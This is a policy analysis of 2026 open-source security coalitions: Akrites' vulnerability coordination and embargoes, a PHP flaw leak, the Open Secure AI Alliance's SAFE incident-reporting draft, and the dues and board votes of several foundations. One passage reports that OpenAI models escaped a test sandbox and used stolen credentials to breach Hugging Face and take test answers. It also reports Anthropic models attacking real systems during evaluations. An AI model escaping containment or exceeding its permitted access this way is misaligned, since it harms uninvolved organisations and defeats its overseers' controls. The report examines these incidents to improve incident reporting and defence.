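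Unpatched systems are still at risk after a patch comes out, because attackers can use AI to work backwards from the patch to the flaw. In its open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites therefore promises to measure success by how many systems install a fix, rather than how many fixes it publishes. This is the right measure, but it will be difficult to track. After Log4Shell, many companies couldn't tell where they were running Log4j, and Akrites will have even less information about other people's computers.

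### The platform and its September start date

Akrites is building its platform on VINCE, a system for coordinating vulnerability reports that a unit of Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020. Akrites has added language models that draft patches and look for duplicate reports. In August, Robinson told Infosecurity Magazine that a first draft of the tools existed and that experts from member companies were about to audit the platform's security and test it with simulated attacks. Akrites then planned to run real and invented reports through the platform, and eventually to release the software for anyone to use.

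These tests are worth doing however long they take, because a database of unpatched flaws in the world's most widely used software would be extremely valuable to a criminal group or an intelligence agency.

Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September 2026. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed by early December that it did, and Akrites does not seem to have published a count of the flaws it has helped to fix. The platform may have started quietly. But a flaw stops being secret once its patch is out, so Akrites could publish a running total of completed repairs, and how long each took, without helping attackers.

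Akrites also has competition as the single place to report a flaw. Less than two weeks before its launch, the security company Chainguard announced Athena, a coalition of more than two dozen financial and technology organisations with a very similar purpose. SecurityWeek noted that many of Akrites' backers were also members of Athena. IBM and Red Hat have Project Lightwell, banks have a group under FINOS, and in July the US government announced a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle. A maintainer who receives reports of the same flaw from all of these groups will be little better off than before they existed.

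### What members owe and what they may see

According to Infosecurity Magazine, each member must supply between one and ten engineers and pay a fee for one of three tiers (Associate, General or Premier). The open letter instead allows participants to choose between contributing engineers, building fixes and funding the engineers who build them, so a company without suitable staff may be able to pay for someone else's.

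| Question | Answer in Akrites' public statements and press coverage |
|---|---|
| Who may join? | Organisations that contribute engineers or money to open-source security |
| What does a member owe? | One to ten engineers, plus a fee that depends on its tier |
| How much is the fee? | No amounts given |
| Who may see an unpatched flaw? | No rule given beyond a promise of confidentiality |
| How long may a flaw stay secret? | No limit given |
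| What happens to a member that leaks? | No penalty given |

The last three answers would normally be in a charter, a participation agreement or an embargo policy, but Akrites does not appear to have published any of these. Other Linux Foundation groups are more open. The *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* for the Confidential Computing Consortium, which works on protecting data while a computer processes it, includes the fund's charter, so outsiders can read the rules before deciding whether to join. Akrites' members have presumably signed a similar agreement. Akrites has not said whether it will follow OpenSSF's usual 90-day limit on secrecy.

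The best clue to Akrites' access rules is the launch announcement, which includes the Traffic Light Protocol in a list of standards. Security teams use the protocol's labels to limit how widely information is shared. Only the individual recipients may see information labeled red. Recipients may share amber information with colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves, but a stricter form of amber excludes clients.

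The choice of label affects who can act on a report early. If an engineer on loan from JPMorganChase helped repair the compression library, a red label would prevent the engineer from warning the bank. With an amber label, the bank could block compressed files on its own network weeks before its competitors learned of the flaw. Under the same label, a security vendor could also protect its paying customers. Akrites should publish its labelling rules, which it could do without revealing any flaws.

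### Do paying members hear first?

Some people at member companies will learn of flaws early because they fix them. The objection is that their employers may benefit too, and that those employers paid to be members.

This may break the Linux Foundation's own rule on sharing important reports with non-members, at least where two companies run the same vulnerable software and only one knows about the flaw. The rule permits a fee, so the foundation could answer that any company may join Akrites. That answer works for a large bank but is a poor one for a web-hosting firm with twelve employees, which can't lend out an engineer and may not be able to afford to hire one.

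Wider access would make leaks more likely. Akrites warns in its letter that the risk grows with each extra party that knows about an unpatched flaw. If every company that could be harmed got an early warning, thousands of companies would have the information, and attackers soon would too. The safest way to satisfy both rules is to tell only the people working on the repair and forbid them to use the information for their employers. Members and non-members would then learn of the flaw at the same time, and the clause on non-member access would have little to apply to.

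Akrites may want an exception for critical infrastructure. It has promised to help operators such as power companies and banks install patches before they are attacked. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, supports a mechanism that gets fixes installed before attackers can exploit a disclosure. This could mean faster installation after publication, or advance copies of fixes for chosen operators. Advance copies might be justified for a hospital network or an electricity grid, but then operators should receive them based on their importance, whether or not they are members.

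Akrites has not directly answered the objection about who learns of a flaw before a fix is available. Robinson describes its sole mission as getting reports to maintainers so that fixes are available to "the whole ecosystem", and Perron's mailing-list messages dealt with the fear of duplicate processes. Akrites could fairly point out that the distros list has given selected organisations early access for years. But those organisations need it to pass the fix on to their users, whereas a bank would mostly be protecting itself.

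Members could also gain from deciding which software gets attention. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told ReversingLabs that the method for choosing "critical" projects would determine whether Akrites protected open source broadly or mainly the founders' own dependencies. A library may be essential to an AI developer but not to a bank, and many libraries matter to neither. Boris Cipot of Black Duck Software worried that one central team could become a bottleneck if reports grow faster than its staff.

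### Packages with no active maintainer

Akrites has offered to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer. This has annoyed some open-source developers more than the secrecy has. Eli Schwartz, whose message Perez (2026) quoted in the oss-security thread, had heard that Akrites would take over any project that didn't fix its software fast enough. He thought companies that had relied on unpaid volunteers for twenty years should pay them instead of replacing them.

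David Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, corrected part of this. The offer applies only where there is no active maintainer, and in other cases fixes go back to the project "on maintainers' terms". Sebastian Pipping (2026) then asked for an official definition of how many weeks without a fix, or without any activity, make a maintainer inactive. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), the Linux kernel developer, suggested that an Alpha-Omega article on abandoned dependencies might show the method Akrites would use. His reply leaves open whether a volunteer who takes a two-month break would count as inactive.

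Emily Shepherd objected that an abandoned project keeps its licence and copyright, and that a licence allowing modified versions may still forbid releasing them under the original name. Aaron Rainbolt (2026) called this splitting hairs. He gave the example of cJSON, an unmaintained library in which AI had found many vulnerabilities, and argued that a repaired copy under a new name was far better than leaving every user exposed. The Linux Foundation has released a renamed copy before with Valkey, which came from the database Redis.

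Rainbolt is right about the benefit of renaming, but he doesn't mention a drawback. Programs that depend on cJSON look for it by name. If the repaired version has a new name, each program's developers have to notice and switch, and developers who have neglected their own software are the least likely to notice. Akrites has promised that fixes will reach everyone quickly, and it can't keep that promise by renaming alone. Where it can find the original author, it would do better to get permission to use the old name.

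Other people in open source are more hopeful. Rebecca Rumbul, who runs the Rust Foundation, said at the launch that companies had taken maintainers' goodwill for granted in security work for too long, and welcomed the promise of money and full-time help. John Bambenek, a security consultant, liked the attempt to build a lasting organisation after a series of one-off efforts. Volunteers will probably judge Akrites by the first few hundred patches they receive.

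### Can a flaw found by AI stay secret?

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN.net, doubts the premise of the scheme. He argues that if one company's AI model can find a flaw, somebody else's can too, so the flaw is not really secret. Keeping quiet about it may only delay the fix.

Akrites' own figures partly support Corbet. A duplicate report usually means a second person has found the same flaw, and there is no reason to think all the finders are honest. But people who replied to him raised good objections. One argued that once the easy flaws are gone, even the best models need careful guidance from someone who knows the project. Another wanted a short private period so that maintainers could look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code.

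Embargoes should be shorter, with a limit that depends on how easily others could find the flaw. If three reporters find it in a week, the response team should assume an attacker will too, and hurry. If an expert needed a month to find it with a model few people can use, there is more to gain from waiting for a careful fix.

Madhavapeddy (2026), who had recently dealt with several open-source security problems, also warned in August that AI agents could now build an attack from a rumour of a bug. Attackers used to need the patch, or at least a description of the bug, but now it may be enough to hear that a particular program has a serious flaw, because an agent can search that program until it finds one. If so, Akrites has to hide the existence of its cases as well as their details, and even an unusual burst of activity by known security engineers could reveal a case.

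### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language is known, provided a test two months later. On 21 October 2026 the project released fixes for two critical flaws that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, according to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026). The Next Web wrote that month that researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models.

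News of the vulnerability leaked before the fixes were released. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites. Many people feared that attackers with AI would act before the repairs were made. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. So the leak was disruptive and expensive, but much less disastrous than Madhavapeddy's warning might have suggested. The conditions that the attack required may have limited the damage, as may the decision by large sites to protect themselves at once.

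No public evidence connects Akrites with the PHP flaws, either as coordinator or as the source of the leak. OpenSSF says engineers paid by the PHP Foundation made the intensive repair and coordination possible. It traces early signs of one flaw to follow-up work on a 2024 audit, which Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded long before Akrites existed. Akrites may have helped in private, but the available evidence isn't enough to count the episode as a success or a failure for it.

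The PHP case shows how much of the work would have been hard for Akrites to centralise. A safe fix needed deep knowledge of PHP and involved difficult choices about compatibility and third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation admitted that it had lacked resources and had weaknesses in how it made decisions. A shared team could have supplied more engineers, but it would still have needed people who know PHP to make those choices, and each added engineer would have been one more person who knew about an unpatched flaw in most of the web.

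On 23 October the PHP project warned that a further security update would fix several flaws, some of them critical. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reported that the project gave few details, except that the critical flaws needed unusual settings. Such a notice lets website owners have staff ready, but it also helps any attacker with an AI agent work out where to look. Akrites will have to decide whether to give advance notice each time it has a serious fix ready, and the case for doing so gets weaker as the agents improve.

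## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its incident exchange

Akrites repairs flaws in ordinary open-source software. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which joined the Linux Foundation about ten weeks after Akrites began, also wants companies to report what goes wrong with their AI agents.

NVIDIA announced the coalition on 27 July 2026. noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance* counted 36 other organisations on NVIDIA's launch list, while Converge Digest put the total at more than 40. The founders included Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Salesforce, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models. By 4 August the coalition had more than 120 members, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Since membership roughly tripled in a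 week, joining probably requires little of most members.

### The case for open models

The alliance's stated purpose is to give defenders AI models and security tools that they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. Much of this depends on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

A break-in at Hugging Face that July gave the founders a good example. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and used it to repel the attacker, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had carried out the attack after escaping their sandbox, or isolated environment, during an internal test of hacking ability. They used stolen credentials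 and previously unknown flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's servers.

The episode only partly supports the alliance's argument. Hugging Face needed a model that would not refuse, but attackers need one too, and anyone can download GLM 5.2.

The alliance's other main argument is easier to accept. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, describes the language model as only one part of an agent. Security also depends on what the agent can access, who approves its actions, and how quickly someone can stop it and undo the damage. For example, if an attacker tricks an agent into trying to delete a database, a separate permission check can still block the command.

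Members have contributed tools for several of these jobs. Microsoft's PyRIT helps testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses, and Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what. Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format for model weights that, unlike some older formats, cannot hide code that runs when someone opens the file. All three were public before the alliance existed, so collecting them in one place makes them easier to find but adds no new protection. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also promised work on repairing and disclosing vulnerabilities, building on Akrites and OpenSSF.

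### Who benefits from open models

NVIDIA sells the chips that organisations need to run open models themselves, so it gains when more of them do. The launch was also well timed for lobbying, because the US government had discussed a ban on open-weight models and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best closed ones. The alliance called for regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Converge Digest reported that the alliance also asked policymakers to support shared investment in test methods, datasets and attack simulations.

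The absent companies also have interests. Five days before the launch, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed-model developers stood to benefit from tighter scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture.

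Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive opposed a ban on open-weight AI but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the claim that open weights necessarily favour defenders over attackers. The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but* says Anthropic stayed out of the alliance because of his concern about the abuse of open models. The absence of OpenAI and Google is harder to explain, because both signed an industry letter supporting open-weight AI on the weekend before the launch.

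### The complaint about a missing charter

In July the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, criticised the new coalition as a standards body without a charter. Without one, a company that donated a tool could not know who would decide whether to recommend it, or how to challenge a decision that favoured NVIDIA's products.

The Cloud Security Alliance runs its own AI security programme and has a seat on CoSAI's technical steering committee, so it competes with the new coalition for members and influence. But Alan Shimel, who runs the technology publisher Techstrong and has no rival programme, had a similar worry. He wrote at the launch that the effort needed "one neutral home". Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, agreed and asked why NVIDIA had not started there.

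### What the Linux Foundation changed

The Linux Foundation announced on 2 September that it had taken over the alliance's governance, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). It published a formal press release on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) reported that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, joined at about the time of the move.

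By September the alliance's home page had a Linux Foundation banner and copyright notice, and linked to the foundation's trademark rules and other policies. The foundation's antitrust policy now applies to the alliance's meetings. The page invites companies, researchers and governments to join, and sends applicants to the foundation's usual enrolment system.

The home page did not include a charter, a list of board members, a common licence or any membership fees. The alliance may well have a charter in its membership contract, as OpenSSF does, and each donated tool presumably keeps its existing licence. An outsider still could not tell from the page how many votes NVIDIA has or whether it has a permanent seat on a board.

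Hosting therefore addressed Shimel's complaint better than it addressed the Cloud Security Alliance's. Vaughan-Nichols expects companies to contribute more readily now that they no longer have to treat the project as NVIDIA's. That seems right, but a dominant sponsor can still steer a hosted project through the project's board. Outsiders cannot judge how independent the project has become from its founder until the alliance publishes its voting rules.

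The move to the Linux Foundation did not bring in OpenAI or Anthropic. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* listed Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral as members in September, but neither of those two. The foundation's support for open weights may not help persuade them to join. It is neutral among vendors, but on the day of the launch it published *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. Its willingness to host a group with these policy aims also weakens one possible explanation for why the AI Alliance incorporated separately, which is that a host would have restricted its lobbying.

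### How the incident exchange would work

The alliance's most ambitious project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed system for reporting and studying failures of AI systems. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft, which the alliance published on 4 August as a request for comments. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange for learning, without blame or enforcement, that would treat open and proprietary systems alike.

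SAFE would cover security incidents, misbehaviour by agents, and near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would clearly count as an incident. If the models had tried to escape their sandbox and failed, that would presumably have been a near miss, and probably worth reporting, because the next sandbox might be weaker.

A member would first warn the organisation its agent had harmed, then any customers whose data or systems were exposed. It would also send SAFE a confidential report. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary from a company that builds web agents, lists the deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive also reported the 72-hour limit for telling customers. The last column of this table shows when each step would have been due if SAFE had existed and the deadlines had run from OpenAI's disclosure.

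| Deadline | Required step | Date, counting from 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Warn the affected organisation | 21 July |
| 72 hours | Warn exposed customers | 24 July |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential report | 27 July |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings | 20 August |
| 90 days | Report on the state of repairs | 19 October |

Companies would also have to preserve evidence in nine categories. An investigator could then see the agent's instructions, the tools it used, its permissions and whether a person approved its actions. The records could also include credentials, software versions and a full timeline. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* argues that such a list also determines which events the institution recognizes. A company with poor logs might have nothing to report and could look safer than a competitor that recorded everything.

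The reviews would cover a company's suppliers as well as its model. One proposed question is whether a cloud, testing, data or tool provider had undermined a safeguard the company was relying on. This is sensible because a developer may believe a test environment is sealed when a contractor has left it connected to the internet.

SAFE would turn recurring failures into public advice that companies could apply without learning whose agent had failed. This advice would include reusable tests, detection rules and sample configurations. For agents that get into real systems by accident, the draft's possible recommendations include blocking all outgoing network traffic by default, restricting the agent to a list of permitted targets, and stopping it automatically whenever its permissions are unclear.

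The draft is less clear about who would read the confidential reports. The proposed members include AI developers, their business customers, cloud companies, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and government and standards bodies. The Linux Foundation says no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, but this does not settle whether a competitor's engineer could open a report. The full records of a successful attack would be hazardous information, much like Akrites' files on unpatched flaws, so SAFE needs strict rules on who can read them before it accepts any.

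### The aviation model

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as its example of a successful exchange. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The US government set up the NASA system soon afterwards so that such lessons would reach everyone.

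*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on a review of earlier research to identify seven features that distinguish reporting systems. Comparing SAFE with aviation's system on those features shows that SAFE has borrowed less from aviation than the analogy suggests.

| Feature | NASA's aviation system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find hazards before they cause accidents | Find recurring failures and publish controls |
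| Who reports, and to whom | Individual pilots, controllers and other staff, to NASA | Member organisations, to SAFE |
| Type of event | Aviation safety problems | AI security incidents and misbehaviour by agents |
| How much harm has happened | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents | Near misses and actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Deadlines for members, with no regulator behind them |
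| Anonymity | NASA removes identities before storing a report | Confidential, with no equivalent process |
| What follows | Safety alerts and a public database | Warnings, public findings and updates on repairs |

Pilots have good reasons to use the NASA system. Their reports go to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, and NASA returns proof of filing. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty.

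SAFE offers companies no such bargain. According to TinyFish, the draft specifies that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the logs a company had preserved to help others learn. TinyFish expects companies to act cautiously as a result. That prediction is fair, but the drafters could not have solved the problem, because only a legislature or regulator can grant immunity. It would also be wrong for a private group to ask Hugging Face to give up its claims against a company whose models had broken into its servers.

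Removing names would not help much either. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes in similar aircraft, so an anonymous report could have come from any of them. But only a handful of companies test frontier models, and anyone who follows the news could identify the developer from a report about a model that escaped its sandbox and attacked a well-known website. The deadline for public findings makes it harder to avoid identifying the developer.

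SAFE would work better if it treated near misses and serious incidents separately. In aviation, official investigators handle accidents, while NASA's system collects reports of smaller events that nobody else would hear about. Companies could report near misses at less risk because there is usually no victim with a legal claim. If the first version of SAFE took only near misses, it would probably collect more reports, and more candid ones, than if it also demanded records of every break-in.

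The proposal had no launch date when it came out, and companies could not yet file reports. In September the alliance's home page still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. People comment on the code-hosting site GitHub, but neither the alliance nor the Linux Foundation appears to have announced how many comments arrived, what changed in response or when a final version is due.

### Collecting incidents without three leading developers

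The two cases that best show the need for SAFE came from companies outside the alliance. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack reached a real cybersecurity company's systems. SAFE's deadlines would bind only members, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have had to meet them.

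SAFE could still learn something from victims such as Hugging Face, which helped write the draft and could hand over records of what the intruder did on its servers. But OpenAI would have the records of the models' instructions, their earlier actions and the weakness in the sandbox. With only Hugging Face's records, investigators could recommend better security for websites, but they would learn little about how to keep a model inside its test environment.

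The gap is smaller for agents already on the market. Many of the alliance's members use models from the three absent companies and keep logs of what those agents did, although their contracts may limit what they can share. SAFE would therefore probably collect more information about agents used in offices than about unreleased models in laboratories, where the most capable systems are. Its statistics would also be a poor basis for comparing open and closed models, because developers of open models would report on themselves while three of the main developers of closed models would not.

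OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents publicly, and SAFE's analysts could study those accounts. But each company chose what to include, and no outside group could ask for the missing logs.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not object to the Linux Foundation itself; all three support Akrites, as Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* points out. The foundation could make SAFE a separate project with its own charter and members, so that Anthropic could report an incident without joining a campaign for open models. Independent staff, rather than engineers on loan from members, would need to read the reports, because a report on a failed test of an unreleased model could reveal what the model can do, and the foundation's antitrust policy bars competitors from discussing each other's product plans.

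## What membership fees buy and how far sponsors steer the work

Dues pay for the staff and services these coalitions rely on, and in most of them a company that pays more gets more votes. The exception is CoSAI, where each sponsor may have one vote on the governing board whatever it pays. The table compares 2026 dues and board seats, using CoSAI's *Join Us* page and the fee lists of three Linux Foundation bodies.

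| Organisation | Tier | Annual dues | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Premier | $70,000 | One each |
| CoSAI | General | $2,600 to $31,500, by headcount | One each |
| CoSAI | Trade associations, academics and some public agencies | $1,300 | One each |
| OpenSSF | Premier | $250,000 | One each |
| OpenSSF | General | $5,000 to $50,000, by headcount | One for every ten members, up to three |
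| OpenSSF | Associate | Free | One between them, whom the board elects |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Platinum | $350,000 | One each |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Gold | $200,000 | One between them |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by headcount | None |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Associate | Free | None |
| Linux Foundation | Platinum | $500,000 | One each, up to 20 |
| Linux Foundation | Gold | $100,000 | Three between them |
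| Linux Foundation | Silver | $5,000 to $20,000, by headcount | One between them |
| Linux Foundation | Associate | Free | None |

Companies in OpenSSF and the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) must also belong to the Linux Foundation, so newcomers pay more than the table shows. OpenSSF charges a new company $270,000 for Premier membership. AAIF caps its Platinum tier at eight companies and has no places left, so a ninth company can't buy a guaranteed seat.

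### One vote each at CoSAI

Google pays CoSAI $70,000 a year as a premier sponsor. A university would pay $1,300 and, like Google, could appoint one voting member of the governing board. For the higher price, OASIS Open gives a premier sponsor more publicity, including its own press release, and lets it direct up to $20,000 of its dues to an extra service or activity. The board has to approve the choice, and the sponsor loses any of the money it doesn't use that year.

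The ten premier sponsors that OASIS named in February 2026 would together pay $700,000 a year and could direct $200,000 of it. A company with at least 2,000 employees would otherwise pay $31,500, so the premier tier costs it $38,500 more. It can direct $20,000 of that, which leaves $18,500 as the price of the other benefits.

The right to appoint a member of the technical steering committee may be worth more than the publicity. Committee rules from CoSAI (2024), last updated in October 2025, give this right to each premier sponsor and each founding sponsor, but not to companies that joined later at the general rate. Organisations that aren't sponsors can hold at most one seat for each active workstream, and the governing board chooses them by consensus. If the eight founders that joined below the premier level are all still sponsors, they and the ten premier sponsors can fill 18 seats. The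 AI Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP hold three, or 14 per cent of the resulting 21.

Equal votes stop the ten premier sponsors from controlling the governing board. Blocking a specification takes 11 of the board's 40 votes, so the sponsors could not block one alone if every other member voted in favour.

Low fees create a different risk, that small members could block a specification every premier sponsor wanted. On the same board of 40, eleven firms with fewer than ten employees each could do so, and together they would pay $28,600 a year. A large company could encourage its small business partners to join and vote its way, much as the steel producers packed the meeting in *Allied Tube*. The partners would first have to accept CoSAI's patent terms, and there is no sign that anyone has tried this.

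### Who holds the votes at OpenSSF

OpenSSF lists 19 people on its governing board, 13 of whom appear to represent Premier members. The chair of the technical advisory council, Zach Steindler, also has a seat but probably has no vote. He works for GitHub, and GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, already have one Premier representative each. Under the OpenSSF charter, companies with the same owner may not hold three votes, and the chair's seat becomes non-voting if it would give them a third.

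| Group | People on the board | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier members | 13 | 13 | 72% |
| General members | 3 | 3 | 17% |
| Associate members | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Individual whom contributors elect | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Technical advisory council | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The limit on related companies is a sensible protection against Microsoft, but in this case it takes away the technical council's vote instead of that of one of Microsoft's paid seats. OpenSSF could fix this by letting the council send another member whenever its chair would have no vote.

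Premier members can approve a budget without votes from any other group, since a simple majority is enough. A Premier member pays five times as much as the largest General member and gets at least ten times the voting power, because at least 30 General members share three representatives. But the Premier companies may disagree with each other, since they include banks, cloud providers and security vendors. Their 13 seats belong to 11 corporate groups, because IBM owns Red Hat and Microsoft owns GitHub.

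### The Agentic AI Foundation and the Linux Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives its top tier, Platinum, a larger share of board seats. Of the eight board members it listed in July 2026, seven (88 per cent) came from Platinum companies and one, from Shopify, represented all the Gold members. The list included nobody from Block, the eighth Platinum company. If Block filled its place, Platinum companies would hold eight of nine seats.

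In February, Nalley named 18 new Gold members, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Lenovo. Another four joined in the following quarter, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). At list prices, those 22 companies pay a total of $4.4 million a year and the eight Platinum companies pay $2.8 million, yet the Gold members share one seat. The founding companies seem to owe their control as much to joining first as to paying more.

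The Linux Foundation's *Bylaws* (2024) allow a board of up to 29 directors. At full size, Platinum members would appoint 20 (69 per cent), Gold members would elect three (10 per cent) and Silver members one (3 per cent). The board would choose the other five, called At-Large directors. In 2025 Silver members elected Emilio Salvador of GitLab, according to the Linux Foundation's *Announcing the Election of Takehisa Katayama and Emilio Salvador to the Board* (2025). Most of the foundation's more than 1,400 member companies are probably Silver, so one director represents a large number of firms with little in common.

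Platinum companies get a board seat without having to win an election. When Google renewed its membership in February 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) described Google's new director, April Kyle Nassi, as joining the board "as a feature of its Platinum membership". Nassi also represents Google on AAIF's board and is its treasurer. The Linux Foundation lists Rudin, who wrote *Coffee & Standards*, as Microsoft's director.

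### How individuals lost their vote in 2016

Individual developers once elected some of the Linux Foundation's directors. Membership cost them $99 a year, according to Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*. Softpedia's *The Linux Foundation No Longer Allows Community Representation* counted 16 directors: ten from Platinum companies, three from Gold, one from Silver and two elected by individual members.

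In January 2016 the Linux Foundation removed individual members' right to vote from its bylaws. These members became "supporters" who could still pay, and the foundation did not announce the change, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership*.

Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer who drew attention to the change, noted that it came soon after Karen Sandler said she would run for one of the seats. Sandler led the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces open-source licences, sometimes against companies. The timing doesn't prove a motive. Jim Zemlin, the foundation's head, replied that the ratio of company to community directors hadn't changed, only the method of choosing the community directors.

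That was a weak defence, because people objected to the method itself. A director elected by developers can oppose the companies and keep the seat, but an appointed director depends on the board for another term. Developers still have an indirect voice. The board must give one At-Large seat to a member of the Technical Advisory Board, which represents Linux kernel developers, and must take that group's advice on whom to choose. Other At-Large directors on the Linux Foundation's list include a former technology chief at an investment bank and the former head of Hewlett Packard's open-source office.

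Company dues have not changed since 2016. Platinum membership still costs $500,000, so inflation has made a company's seat considerably cheaper in real terms.

The foundation could have kept individual voting. The OpenInfra Foundation, which grew out of the cloud software project OpenStack, made individuals one of three classes of member in its bylaws, alongside Gold and Platinum companies.

### Staff time

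OpenStack also shows that companies have influence beyond their votes. In *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems*, Zhang, Stol, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied contributions to OpenStack over many releases, using a measure from economics to identify code repositories that one company dominated. They found domination in more than 73 per cent of the repositories, and about a quarter of the participating companies dominated at least one repository in each release. So individuals could vote for directors while a single employer's engineers did most of the work on a given component.

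The projects dominated by one company were also less likely to survive. It is hard to tell whether dominance caused them to fail, because in some of the projects studied, a company dominated only because everyone else had left. Either way, a project that depends on one employer is vulnerable when that employer changes its plans.

CoSAI's rules favour sponsors that can spare people. A member of the technical steering committee loses the right to vote after missing two meetings in a row, unless an alternate attends or the member gives notice. CoSAI also expects contributors to attend workstream meetings regularly and show commitment over time. These rules keep a committee working, but they are easier to follow for an engineer who attends on work time than for a volunteer with another job.

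Staff time can also cost far more than dues. In its 2022 plan, OpenSSF assumed that a technical post would cost $300,000 a year. At that rate, one full-time engineer costs more than four premier sponsorships of CoSAI. Akrites recognises this by asking members for engineers as well as fees.

CoSAI's leadership fits the same pattern. Employees of Google, IBM, Cisco and Anthropic co-chair its board and technical steering committee. Google and IBM are premier sponsors, but Cisco and Anthropic are founders that were not on the premier list in February 2026. Being a founder and providing a suitable person seem to matter at least as much as paying $70,000 for the most expensive tier.

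Elections among contributors produce similar results. According to OpenSSF, the people contributors have elected to its technical advisory council include employees of GitHub, Microsoft and Intel, and a co-founder of the start-up Kusari. The board's three appointees work for Bloomberg, Ericsson and the software company DeployHub. Small companies can win places, but the people who do enough work to become well known usually have an employer who pays for it.

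### Donated starting material

A company can also shape a project by giving it a first draft. Most contributors will correct and extend a draft rather than start again, so they inherit its categories and framing of the problem. Google's Risk Map and Cisco's Project CodeGuard both entered CoSAI this way.

| Material | Who supplied it | Who controls it formally |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Map | Google | Maintainers under CoSAI's governing board |
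| Project CodeGuard | Cisco | Maintainers under CoSAI's governing board |
| The four workstreams' papers | CoSAI's contributors | Workstream leads, whom the technical steering committee selects, and other maintainers |

Both donors have transferred formal control to CoSAI, but the transfer doesn't show who accepts or rejects changes day to day. CoSAI's main GitHub page lists the chairs but not each repository's maintainers or their employers. The donors may well still do most of the work, since their engineers know the material best.

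Google's donation seems to have affected what people work on. CoSAI's workstream on risk governance is supposed to develop a taxonomy of AI security risks and controls, but Google's Risk Map already provides one. In July 2026 the map's repository had 35 forks, or copies, while the workstream's own repository had five. People may just prefer a working tool to a collection of documents, and a fork doesn't show whether its owner contributed anything.

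Donation brings publicity as well. CoSAI's *News & Blogs* page lists two separate items about Cisco's gift on 9 February 2026.

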